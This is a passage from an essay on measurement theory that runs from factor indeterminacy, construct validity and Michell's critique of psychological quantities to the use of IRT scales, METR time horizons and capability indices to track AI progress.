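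A reader's comment on the post raised a problem that invariance tests can miss. As with "gavagai", respondents fill in the content of "I often feel anxious" themselves, and each may average over the situations in their own life. If men and women become anxious in different situations, the scale can pass every invariance test even though the trait works differently in the two groups.

### What the indicators leave undetermined

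Even a model that fits every group does not determine anyone's position on the factor, a problem known as factor indeterminacy. In the four-test example, the scores account for only 78 percent of the factor's variance, so two versions of the factor that satisfy the model equally well can have a correlation as low as 0.784 − 0.216, or 0.57.

Any variable that is unrelated to the tests can supply the missing 22 percent. If the pupils' house numbers are unrelated to their scores, a researcher can rescale them to a variance of 0.216 and add them to the part of the factor that the scores predict. The result meets every requirement of the factor model and correlates with house number at √0.216, or 0.46. This version is surely not the ability that produced the scores, as a realist would say, but the four scores alone can't rule it out.

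With ten tests of each kind, the scores would account for 97 percent of the factor's variance, and the lowest possible correlation between two versions of the factor would be 0.95. But a well-determined factor may still be meaningless. If the lorem ipsum items all have the same loading, they account for 96 percent of their factor's variance, far more than the four ability tests do for theirs.

### Evidence that does more than fit

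Researchers can go beyond fit by predicting how a new indicator will behave. If a fifth test, number series, correlates at 0.48 with vocabulary, whose loading is 0.8, then its own loading must be 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. The model then predicts correlations of 0.42 with analogies, 0.36 with arithmetic and 0.30 with puzzles, any of which could turn out to be wrong. The new test has to differ in content from the old ones, since a ninth rewording of the gavagai question would probably fit as well as the other eight. Even if the predictions held, they would not establish a common cause, because Thomson's overlapping elements can produce the same correlations.

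An experiment that changes the attribute is more informative. A lecture that persuades people that intelligence can grow should raise their scores on Dweck's scale. It should also raise the gavagai scores of those who take "gavagai" to mean intelligence, and affect other people's less. But the lecture may only teach people which answers the researcher wants, so the study should also measure behaviour, such as whether they choose harder problems.

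Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made such predictions central to validation in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They held that an attribute gets its scientific meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other attributes and to what can be observed. A theory of exam anxiety might predict that anxiety rises as the exam approaches, falls with practice and harms performance on hard questions more than on easy ones. If the scores do not fit these predictions, the test may be measuring something else, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have tested it poorly.

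When a prediction fails, however, a researcher can always blame the theory or the study and keep the test. The network also has to make definite predictions. If the theory predicts only that two scores will correlate positively, even a correlation of 0.09 seems to confirm it.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a stricter comparison in 1959. They asked researchers to measure at least two attributes by at least two methods. Suppose people rate their own kindness and diligence, and a friend rates them too. The two ratings of kindness should correlate, which is convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly than self-rated kindness does with self-rated diligence, which is part of discriminant validity. If the two correlations are 0.45 and 0.30, the ratings pass this comparison. If they are 0.20 and 0.60, the self-ratings probably reflect how favourably people see themselves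 more than how kind or diligent they are.

By this standard, the correlation of 0.41 between the gavagai and intelligence scales is not good evidence of convergence, because both scales are self-reports with almost identical sentences. Hussey and Hughes did not test convergent or discriminant validity, as Schimmack also complained, so their results cannot show how much of the variance in an extraversion score comes from extraversion.

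### Correlations predicted from wording

Two scales may also correlate simply because their items mean similar things. Researchers can now estimate this similarity from the wording alone, using a language model that represents each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Items with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. Researchers can then compare the similarities between embeddings with the correlations between people's answers.

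Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, did this with older language software and surveys about leadership and motivation at work. Similarity in meaning explained 60 to 86 percent of the variance in the response patterns. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* (2025) compared ten newer models on a 42-item questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress. With the best of them, a large GPT model, the structure of the wording correlated with the structure of the scores at 0.77. The same model's correlation was 0.67 on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The correlations for BERT, an older model, were only 0.50 and 0.20, so the result depends heavily on the choice of language model. The 0.77 is also somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of ten models.

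*What are we really measuring* calls this a "semantic confound". It argues that if a language model with no emotions can predict how answers about emotions go together, the pattern may come from language instead of from the respondents' minds. But people use words like "nervous" and "tense" in similar contexts partly because the same people tend to be both. *SEMbeddings* (2025) similarly says that the associations between words partly mirror those between behaviours and feelings. Successful prediction from wording therefore doesn't rule out a real trait.

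The predictions also concern relations between items, not individual people. From the text of a questionnaire, a language model may predict that people who report low mood will also report hopelessness, but not whether John will report either. John's score may still be a good measure of his depression. But the factor structure loses value as evidence, because we learn little from finding it in the data if we could have predicted it from the wording.

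Researchers can use this before they collect any answers. *SEMbeddings* looks for pairs of items so similar in wording that a planned factor model will probably fit badly. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024) recommends checking how far wording alone predicts the relations between scales in a network like Cronbach and Meehl's. The relations that wording does not predict are more informative. If people who score high on a persistence questionnaire also work longer on an unsolvable puzzle, similar wording cannot explain it, because the puzzle score does not come from a verbal answer. Rhemtulla and colleagues recommended such behavioural measures after seeing how consistently people answered questions about gavagai.

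## Is an inferred attribute a quantity?

Suppose a depression scale passes all these checks, and one patient's score drops from 20 to 15 while another's drops from 10 to 5. A researcher who averages such changes to judge an antidepressant assumes that both patients improved by the same amount. That assumption makes sense only if depression severity is a quantity, so that differences in severity have sizes. If severity is only ordinal, one patient can be more depressed than another, but there is no fact about how much more. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists treat the attributes they study as quantities without seriously testing whether they are.

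### What makes an attribute a quantity

Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, uses a definition that the mathematician Otto Hölder worked out in 1901. The difference between two lengths is a length, and lengths add up to the same total in any order. Because of this additive structure, the ratio of any length to any other is a number, and measuring means finding or estimating that number.

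People can often rank things by an attribute that has no additive structure, so a ranking does not show that the attribute is a quantity. One can test length directly by laying two rods end to end in either order and checking that they span the same distance. Nobody can do this with temperatures, so the evidence that temperature is a quantity is entirely indirect. Michell accepts indirect evidence, but says that psychologists mostly built instruments without first testing whether the attribute was a quantity. He partly blames S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Numbering footballers' shirts is measurement by that definition. Michell looked up 44 psychology books in a university library, and 39 gave a definition of this form.

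In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), Joel Michell called psychometrics pathological because psychometricians accept the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantities and ignore the fact that it is untested. One can reject that label and still think the hypothesis needs evidence.

### The same answers on two scales

A well-fitting IRT model may look like such evidence, since it places every person at a number. In the Rasch model, a person of ability t solves an item of difficulty b with probability

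P = 1/(1 + exp(−(t − b)))

Now replace t by T = exp(t) and b by B = exp(b). The same formula becomes

P = T/(T + B)

For an item with b = 2, and therefore B = 7.4, the two versions give:

| Pupil | Ability t | Ability T | Probability of solving the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Second | 2 | 7.4 | 0.50 |
| Third | 3 | 20.1 | 0.73 |

The two scales also give the same probabilities for every other item, so no set of answers could be evidence for one scale over the other. But if one pupil moves from 1 to 2 on the first scale and another moves from 2 to 3, their gains are equal on that scale and are 4.7 and 12.7 on the second. A good fit therefore cannot establish that two gains are equal, whether in a child's reading or in the capabilities of successive AI systems.

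Even the order of two averages can change with the scale. If one group has pupils at 1 and 3 on the first scale, and another has two pupils at 2.1, the second group has the higher average on that scale (2.1 to 2) but the lower average on the other (8.2 to 11.4).

### What conjoint measurement would require

R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (1964) how one could find additive structure without laying anything end to end. Their method requires two factors that jointly affect a third variable, and it uses only the order of the results. Suppose that people at three levels of ability try three items, and that we know the proportion who solve each one:

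| Ability | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In the table, abler people do better on every item, and everyone does better on easier items. Low-ability people do better on the medium item (0.40) than middle-ability people do on the hard one (0.30), so switching from the hard item to the medium one helps more than moving from low to middle ability. Switching from the medium item to the easy one also helps more than moving from middle to high ability, because middle-ability people do better on the easy item (0.80) than high-ability people do on the medium one (0.70). If ability and easiness add up, switching from hard to easy must then help more than moving from low to high. Low-ability people should therefore do better on the easy item than high-ability people do on the hard one,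 but they do worse (0.55 versus 0.60).

This requirement is called double cancellation. Since the table violates it, no values for ability and easiness can give sums in the same order as the nine proportions. If the 0.55 were 0.65, abilities of 0, 1 and 4 and easiness values of 0, 2 and 5.5 would give the right order. Abilities of 0, 1 and 5 and easiness values of 0, 3 and 7.5 would too, so a table this small only loosely constrains the distances between values. Larger tables constrain them more tightly and allow further tests of the same kind.

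Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972) applied the method to hearing in *Binaural additivity of loudness*. They found that the two ears' contributions to loudness add up, as long as both ears receive some sound. Experimenters cannot set a pupil's ability the way they can set the sound at each ear.

### Does the Rasch model already supply it?

In the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of success is t − b, which is ability plus easiness. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), therefore present it as a form of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. They scored 490 released convicts on nine items that help to predict success on parole, such as having no history of drug use. The Rasch estimates for the convicts correlated at 0.997 with estimates from a program that searches for the best additive scale. This agreement is limited evidence for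 the model, because both methods fit sums to the same answers. In a stricter test, the difficulty of six of the nine items varied between low and high scorers, which should not happen if the model is true.

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) also defend item response models. They say that researchers regularly reject such models for poor fit, and that checking fit tests the assumption of quantity together with the model's other assumptions. They add that no science can test a hypothesis entirely on its own. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) replies that the textbooks he examined never mention a non-quantitative attribute as a possible reason for misfit, and that researchers usually drop the poorly fitting items instead. He also points out that the Rasch model has fitted answers to tasks based on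 Jean Piaget's theory of child development, which predicts only an order.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, argues that all the information about distances in the Rasch model comes from the assumed shape of the error. On a test without error, pupils would solve every item up to their own level and none above it. Their answers would rank the pupils and items but would not show how far apart they are, so a test without error would measure less. Michell compares this to planets that an astronomer can see only through a haze and that vanish when it clears.

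The comparison goes too far, because error can carry information. Suppose a scale shows only whole kilograms, and we add random jolts, evenly spread between −0.5 and +0.5 kg, while repeatedly weighing a 3.3 kg bag. The scale will show 4 about 30 percent of the time and 3 otherwise, so the readings will average about 3.3 kg. But this works because we know how the jolts are distributed. Psychologists would need similar knowledge of the errors on a mathematics test. The diffusion model is an attempt to derive the shape of the error distribution from a theory of how people answer, but other processes produce the same shape.

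Failing a conjoint test does not settle whether an attribute is a quantity either. Borsboom and Mellenbergh note that one item may be harder than another for very intelligent people but easier for everyone else, perhaps because the very intelligent suspect a trick. The order of difficulty also reverses for two items with a difficulty of 1 and discriminations of 2 and 0.5. People at θ = 0 solve them with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.38, and people at θ = 2 with 0.88 and 0.62. Because of this reversal, ability and easiness cannot be additive, even though θ is defined as a quantity in the model.

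If the Rasch model were exactly true, equal steps on the t scale would have a definite meaning, because each step of 1 would offset an increase of 1 in item difficulty. These steps would correspond to equal ratios on the T scale. But we cannot tell from answers to test items whether equal steps on the t scale also represent equal amounts of learning.

### Living with order

In 2009, Günter Trendler went further than Michell and argued that psychological measurement is impossible because researchers cannot control psychological phenomena well enough to establish quantities. Keith Markus and Borsboom replied in *The cat came back* (2012) that Trendler confuses what must be true for measurement with what researchers must know. They added that his argument, if it worked, would also rule out qualitative claims about psychology. Their reply is a strong objection to Trendler's claim, but it provides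 none of the evidence Michell asks for.

According to *Measurement Theory*, an online course text, Sijtsma noted in 2012 that taking Michell's position seriously would require major changes in psychology. That may explain why so few psychologists take it seriously, but it is no reason to think he is wrong.

A more practical reply is that many uses of tests need only an order. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom point out in their *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* that decisions based on tests are often yes-or-no or use a few broad levels. A school that gives extra help to the 20 weakest readers out of 100 will choose the same children on the t scale as on the T scale. Some comparisons of averages also need only an order. If a treated group and a comparison group are the same size, and the treated patients are less depressed at every rank from mildest to most severe, the treated group's average is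 lower on any scale that keeps the order. But an order is not enough to decide whether a drug helps severe cases more than mild ones.

### Is the attribute itself only an order?

In later work, Michell argues that psychological attributes are probably ordinal in themselves. Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed* examines the argument through one of Michell's examples, a scale of how independently elderly people can live. People tend to lose abilities such as climbing stairs and bathing in a fixed order. Someone who can do everything a neighbour can, and more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, so Michell thinks it makes no sense to ask which is larger. He says the same of mathematical ability, because harder problems require different knowledge from easier ones.

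Larroulet Philippi objects that, on Michell's account, independence is often not even ordinal. If Olga can bathe but not climb stairs, and Peter can climb stairs but not bathe, neither is more independent than the other, and they are not equally independent. More importantly, Michell treats the attribute as the set of abilities, which is a formative view. Psychometricians who regard the abilities as manifestations of an underlying attribute can accept that the manifestations differ in kind and still suppose that the attribute is a quantity, but they then need to explain what that attribute is.

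Medieval followers of Aristotle made a similar objection to measuring heat. They argued that putting two warm bodies together does not make a hotter one, whereas joining two lengths makes a longer one, and that each degree of heat was a different quality. They were wrong about heat, and some psychologists hope Michell is wrong in the same way.

### What thermometry had

The first instruments for heat were thermoscopes, which showed only whether something was hotter or colder. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, credits the chemist Joseph Black's work around 1760 with making it possible to distinguish thermoscopes from true thermometers. Nobody knew at the time that heat had to do with the motion of molecules.

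Even the fixed points of the temperature scale were hard to establish. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, drawing on the historian Hasok Chang, explains that eighteenth-century scientists could not assume that water always boiled at the same temperature. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to bring some order to thermometry. Choosing a thermometer fluid raised a problem much like the choice between t and T. To find out whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, one seems to need a thermometer that is already correct.

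Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing water. Mixing equal amounts at 20 and 60 degrees should give water at 40 degrees, and mercury thermometers came closer to such predictions than thermometers filled with the other fluids he tried. His test assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, which others questioned. In the 1840s Victor Regnault relied on a weaker requirement, that thermometers of the same type should agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

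Mixing water also shows why one temperature scale is preferable to another. If 20, 40 and 60 degrees are relabeled as 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, mixing equal amounts of the coldest and hottest water gives 7.4, although the average of their labels is 11.4. A more complicated law of mixing could fit this scale, but the law for the expansion of gases would need changing too. The Rasch model relates ability only to answers, so replacing t with T makes no other law more complicated.

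Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, think psychology can learn from the history of thermometry. That history supports treating quantity as a working hypothesis that researchers may adopt before they can prove it. It cannot show that the hypothesis will succeed for anxiety or verbal ability, and Michell rightly points out that temperature's turning out to be a quantity does not mean that everything that comes in degrees is one. De Luc and Regnault could also produce the temperatures they wanted, and they had numerical predictions that could count against an instrument. Test constructors who drop misfitting items, by contrast, rarely revise their theory of the attribute.

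A single psychological term may cover several attributes. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, points out that "impaired concentration" can mean a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic, which probably have different causes and effects. He concludes that psychological measurement differs fundamentally from physical measurement but can still be useful. Such confusion need not be permanent. People before Joseph Black also confused heat with temperature, and physicists made progress by separating them.

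Larroulet Philippi thinks earthquakes are a better model for psychology than temperature, because seismologists, like psychologists, could not produce at will what they wanted to measure. Early scales combined effects such as frightened people and falling plaster, much as a depression score combines symptoms. In 1935 Charles Richter instead proposed that earthquakes have a magnitude that determines how far a standard seismometer swings at a given distance. This could have turned out false, because it required stations in different places to assign the same earthquake the same magnitude. It also required that if one earthquake produced ten times the swing of another at 100 kilometres, it did so at 300 as well. Richter's first scale covered only southern California, and later work found problems with it that led to better scales.

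The Lexile programme for measuring reading ability attempts something similar. It predicts how difficult a text will be from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words, before anyone answers a question about it. If Mia's odds of a correct answer are 8 to 1 on an easy text and Tom's are 4 to 1, then on a harder text where hers are 2 to 1, his should be 1 to 1. A pupil should also receive the same ability estimate from easy and hard texts. Larroulet Philippi does not claim that the programme has measured reading ability as a quantity, and he considers such attempts unusual in the human sciences.

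## How are AI capabilities inferred from benchmark scores?

Like psychologists, people who evaluate AI systems cannot directly observe what they want to measure. A system's capability is what it is able to do, but evaluators see only its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. For example, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, HumanEval of short programming tasks, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. To infer capabilities from these scores, researchers use factor analysis or IRT, treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

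In one way, AI models are easier to test than people. Unless its developer has added a memory feature, a model starts each session with no memory of the last, so researchers can set it the same task many times and count how often it succeeds. A person would remember the earlier attempts. But there are far fewer models than people, many of them are modified copies of others, and developers know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on them.

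### Factor analyses with models as subjects

Ryan Burnell and colleagues published an early factor analysis of benchmark scores in 2023, using 29 language models and 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the scores better than one. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, more than the 40 to 60 percent typical of human intelligence tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

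Shares of variance are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the number of tests. If k tests all correlate at r, the first principal component accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.56, the first principal component explains 58 percent of the variance with 27 tests but 65 percent with five. A study with fewer benchmarks will therefore report a larger share even if the correlations are no higher.

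A strong general factor also does not mean that a model does equally well on everything. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test in which people search boxes for hidden tokens while avoiding boxes they have already ruled out. The models received a full record of their earlier moves, so they didn't need to remember anything. GPT-5 still scored only 0.631 out of 1 when it saw just pictures of the boxes, but 0.989 when the pictures came with a text description that added no new information.

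Krakauer (2026) asks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* whether the general factor has changed as models have developed. He collected the published scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks he treated as core, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. He then split the models by release date and used four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH (a set of competition problems).

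| Release date | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer connects the fall from 92 to 64 percent with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. These steps help more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts, so a second dimension seems to appear, running from depth of search to breadth of recall.

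The explanation is plausible, but the last row contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Even if four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component of four models' scores would account for about 60 percent of the variance on average by chance. A result of 64 percent therefore provides almost no evidence about whether these models share a general factor.

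Correlations also shrink when the subjects resemble each other. Suppose two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9 on capability, so they correlate at 0.81 across all models. Among models whose capabilities have only a third of the standard deviation, the variance due to capability falls from 0.81 to 0.09, while the error variance stays at 0.19. The correlation is then 0.09/0.28, or 0.32, although both benchmarks measure the same capability as accurately as before. Something like this may have happened here, because two of the late models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, are tied at the top of the scale on Krakauer's own general score.

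### Six structures for four thousand models

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used far more data, from over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used six benchmarks. They analysed answers to individual questions instead of total scores. Because the benchmarks contain thousands of questions, the researchers repeatedly drew a small sample from each benchmark, fitted six structures to every sample and averaged the results. They also withheld some answers and checked how well each structure predicted them.

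The table's last column gives the probability that a structure assigns a higher probability of being right to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Structure | RMSEA | Prediction of withheld answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor above six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
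| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated narrow factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure, in the last row, fits best but predicts withheld answers much worse than the ordinary bifactor model. Bonifay and colleagues described this danger, and comparing fit alone would have led to the wrong choice. Prediction alone is not enough either. Six unrelated factors predict as well as the bifactor model, presumably because an AI model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to predict a missing one, whether or not the benchmarks correlate. But the six-factor structure implies that the benchmarks are uncorrelated, and its high RMSEA counts against it. Together, fit and prediction favour a general factor plus something specific to each benchmark.

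No structure removed all the dependence between questions, so local independence fails to some extent whichever structure is right. The sample also contains fewer independent models than its size suggests, because many entries on the leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. The study therefore resembles a survey of intelligence in which most participants come from a few large families. The submitter's identity accounted for about 9 percent of the variance relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did.

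### Putting models on one scale

Forecasters and companies usually want a single number for each model. An average score won't do, because benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, and old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this with the equation

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter IRT model with a whole benchmark in place of an item, and the proportion of tasks solved in place of the probability of a right answer. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope is low if a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because scores then rise only slowly with capability.

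Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does multiplying every C and D by a constant and dividing every slope by that constant. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

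Two models can be compared even if they haven't been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model has been tested only on an easy benchmark, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and a new model only on a hard one, whose difficulty and slope are unknown. Two other models have been tested on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | – | 1 |
| First link | 88% | 12% | 2 |
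| Second link | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| New | – | 88% | 4 |

On the easy benchmark, a model's capability equals the logarithm of its odds of success, ln(score/(1 − score)). The old model's capability is 1, and the linking models' capabilities are 2 and 3. On the hard benchmark, the linking models' log odds are −2 and 0. Log odds therefore rise by 2 when capability rises by 1, so the slope is 2. The difficulty is 3, the capability of the linking model that scores 50 percent. The new model's log odds on the hard benchmark are 2, so its capability is 3 + 2/2 = 4. The equation also predicts the unobserved scores, which are 2 percent for the old model on the hard benchmark and 98 percent for the new model on the easy one.

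When scores are close to the maximum, a small change in one score can greatly change the capability estimates. If the second linking model had scored 97 percent instead of 95 on the easy benchmark, perhaps because someone had corrected a few errors in the answer key, its estimated capability would be 3.5, and the new model's would rise from 4 to almost 5. In practice, a single score matters much less, because each model needs scores on at least four benchmarks and many models link each pair of benchmarks.

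On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 a year. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what models can do, and their prediction errors show where it falls short. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse pattern.

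The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with more recent data and larger numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 154, with an uncertainty interval of 152 to 158. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the release of the first reasoning models.

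Estimates of speed depend on the distances between models on a scale, not just their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from 4,605 scores to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability is falling. Ten benchmarks linked the older models to the newer ones, and six of them showed signs that some models might have been trained on their questions. When Zhu removed these six, the ranking of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998). But under one common correction for measurement error, the annual fall in the logarithm of the price shrank by 0.40, to roughly half its previous size, because the removal had changed the distances between models. No set of scores determines these distances uniquely.

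### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, determines the difficulty of a task before any model attempts it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a set of mostly software tasks and used these times to measure difficulty. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

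Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a human needs and h is the horizon. This is again the IRT equation, but the difficulty, log t, comes from human experts instead of from the models' own results. If h is 60 minutes and each doubling of a task's length lowers the log odds of success by 0.7, the model completes 67 percent of half-hour tasks and 80 percent of 15-minute tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only 15 minutes.

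Like the Lexile programme for reading, the time-horizon approach rests on a testable claim, that tasks that take people longer should also be harder for AI, and by a regular amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. The relation was close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this flat stretch.

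The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and has to guess the time if nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in these times as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10 percent in every variant of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that doubles all the human times also doubles every horizon, which leaves the growth rate the same.

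The most capable models are now difficult to measure in this way. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved so many of METR's tasks that few hard ones were left to locate the point at which it fails half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When models designed new evaluations for METR, the staff found none of them useful.

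Ho and colleagues checked their capability scale against these horizons and found a close relation (an R² of 0.85):

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-4o a time horizon of about 7 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours. A rise of 0.55 in capability, roughly a year's progress, multiplies the horizon by 7.6. Linear growth in capability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, as with the scales t and T in the Rasch model.

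Such a formula can also give estimates for models whose horizons nobody has measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' actual use of AI. For an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading. The comparison does show that a 20-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any 20-hour job. But the two sets of figures could both be correct, because they describe different kinds of work. METR's original tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, while employees' requests may be vague or even impossible.

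### Decisions that depend on the scores

Economists already use capability scales in financial calculations. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, fitted a one-factor IRT model to benchmark results and combined it with weekly sales from an online marketplace for AI models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks. They could predict the rate of decline from the growth in rivals' estimated capability and buyers' sensitivity to capability. Investors who expected a model to earn money for as long as its hardware lasts would therefore considerably overestimate its value.

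Companies also use the scores to judge whether AI progress is speeding up, which would raise the risk that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can supervise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It estimated the model's capability with its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic then fitted one straight line to its earlier models' scores over time and a steeper one to its later models' scores. If the lines met at Claude Opus 4.5, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If they met at the next model, Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.28.

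When the two lines meet at the later point, the second line depends almost entirely on the score of one model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. Its next release, Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend. Based on these scores alone, the jump could have come from a single unusually strong model.

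Later evidence makes a lasting acceleration more likely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had access to confidential information, but outsiders can check little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

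Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking progress by pretraining loss instead of benchmarks. AI developers first train a language model to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki published the loss for OpenAI's models and suggested that companies agree on common limits based partly on it. Each company would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

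The loss has the advantage that one can observe it directly, without estimating a latent variable. But it describes a model only after the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, that the loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. The loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the figure through the way they train and test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. It also gives some of Anthropic's figures, including these for OpenAI's models:

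| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

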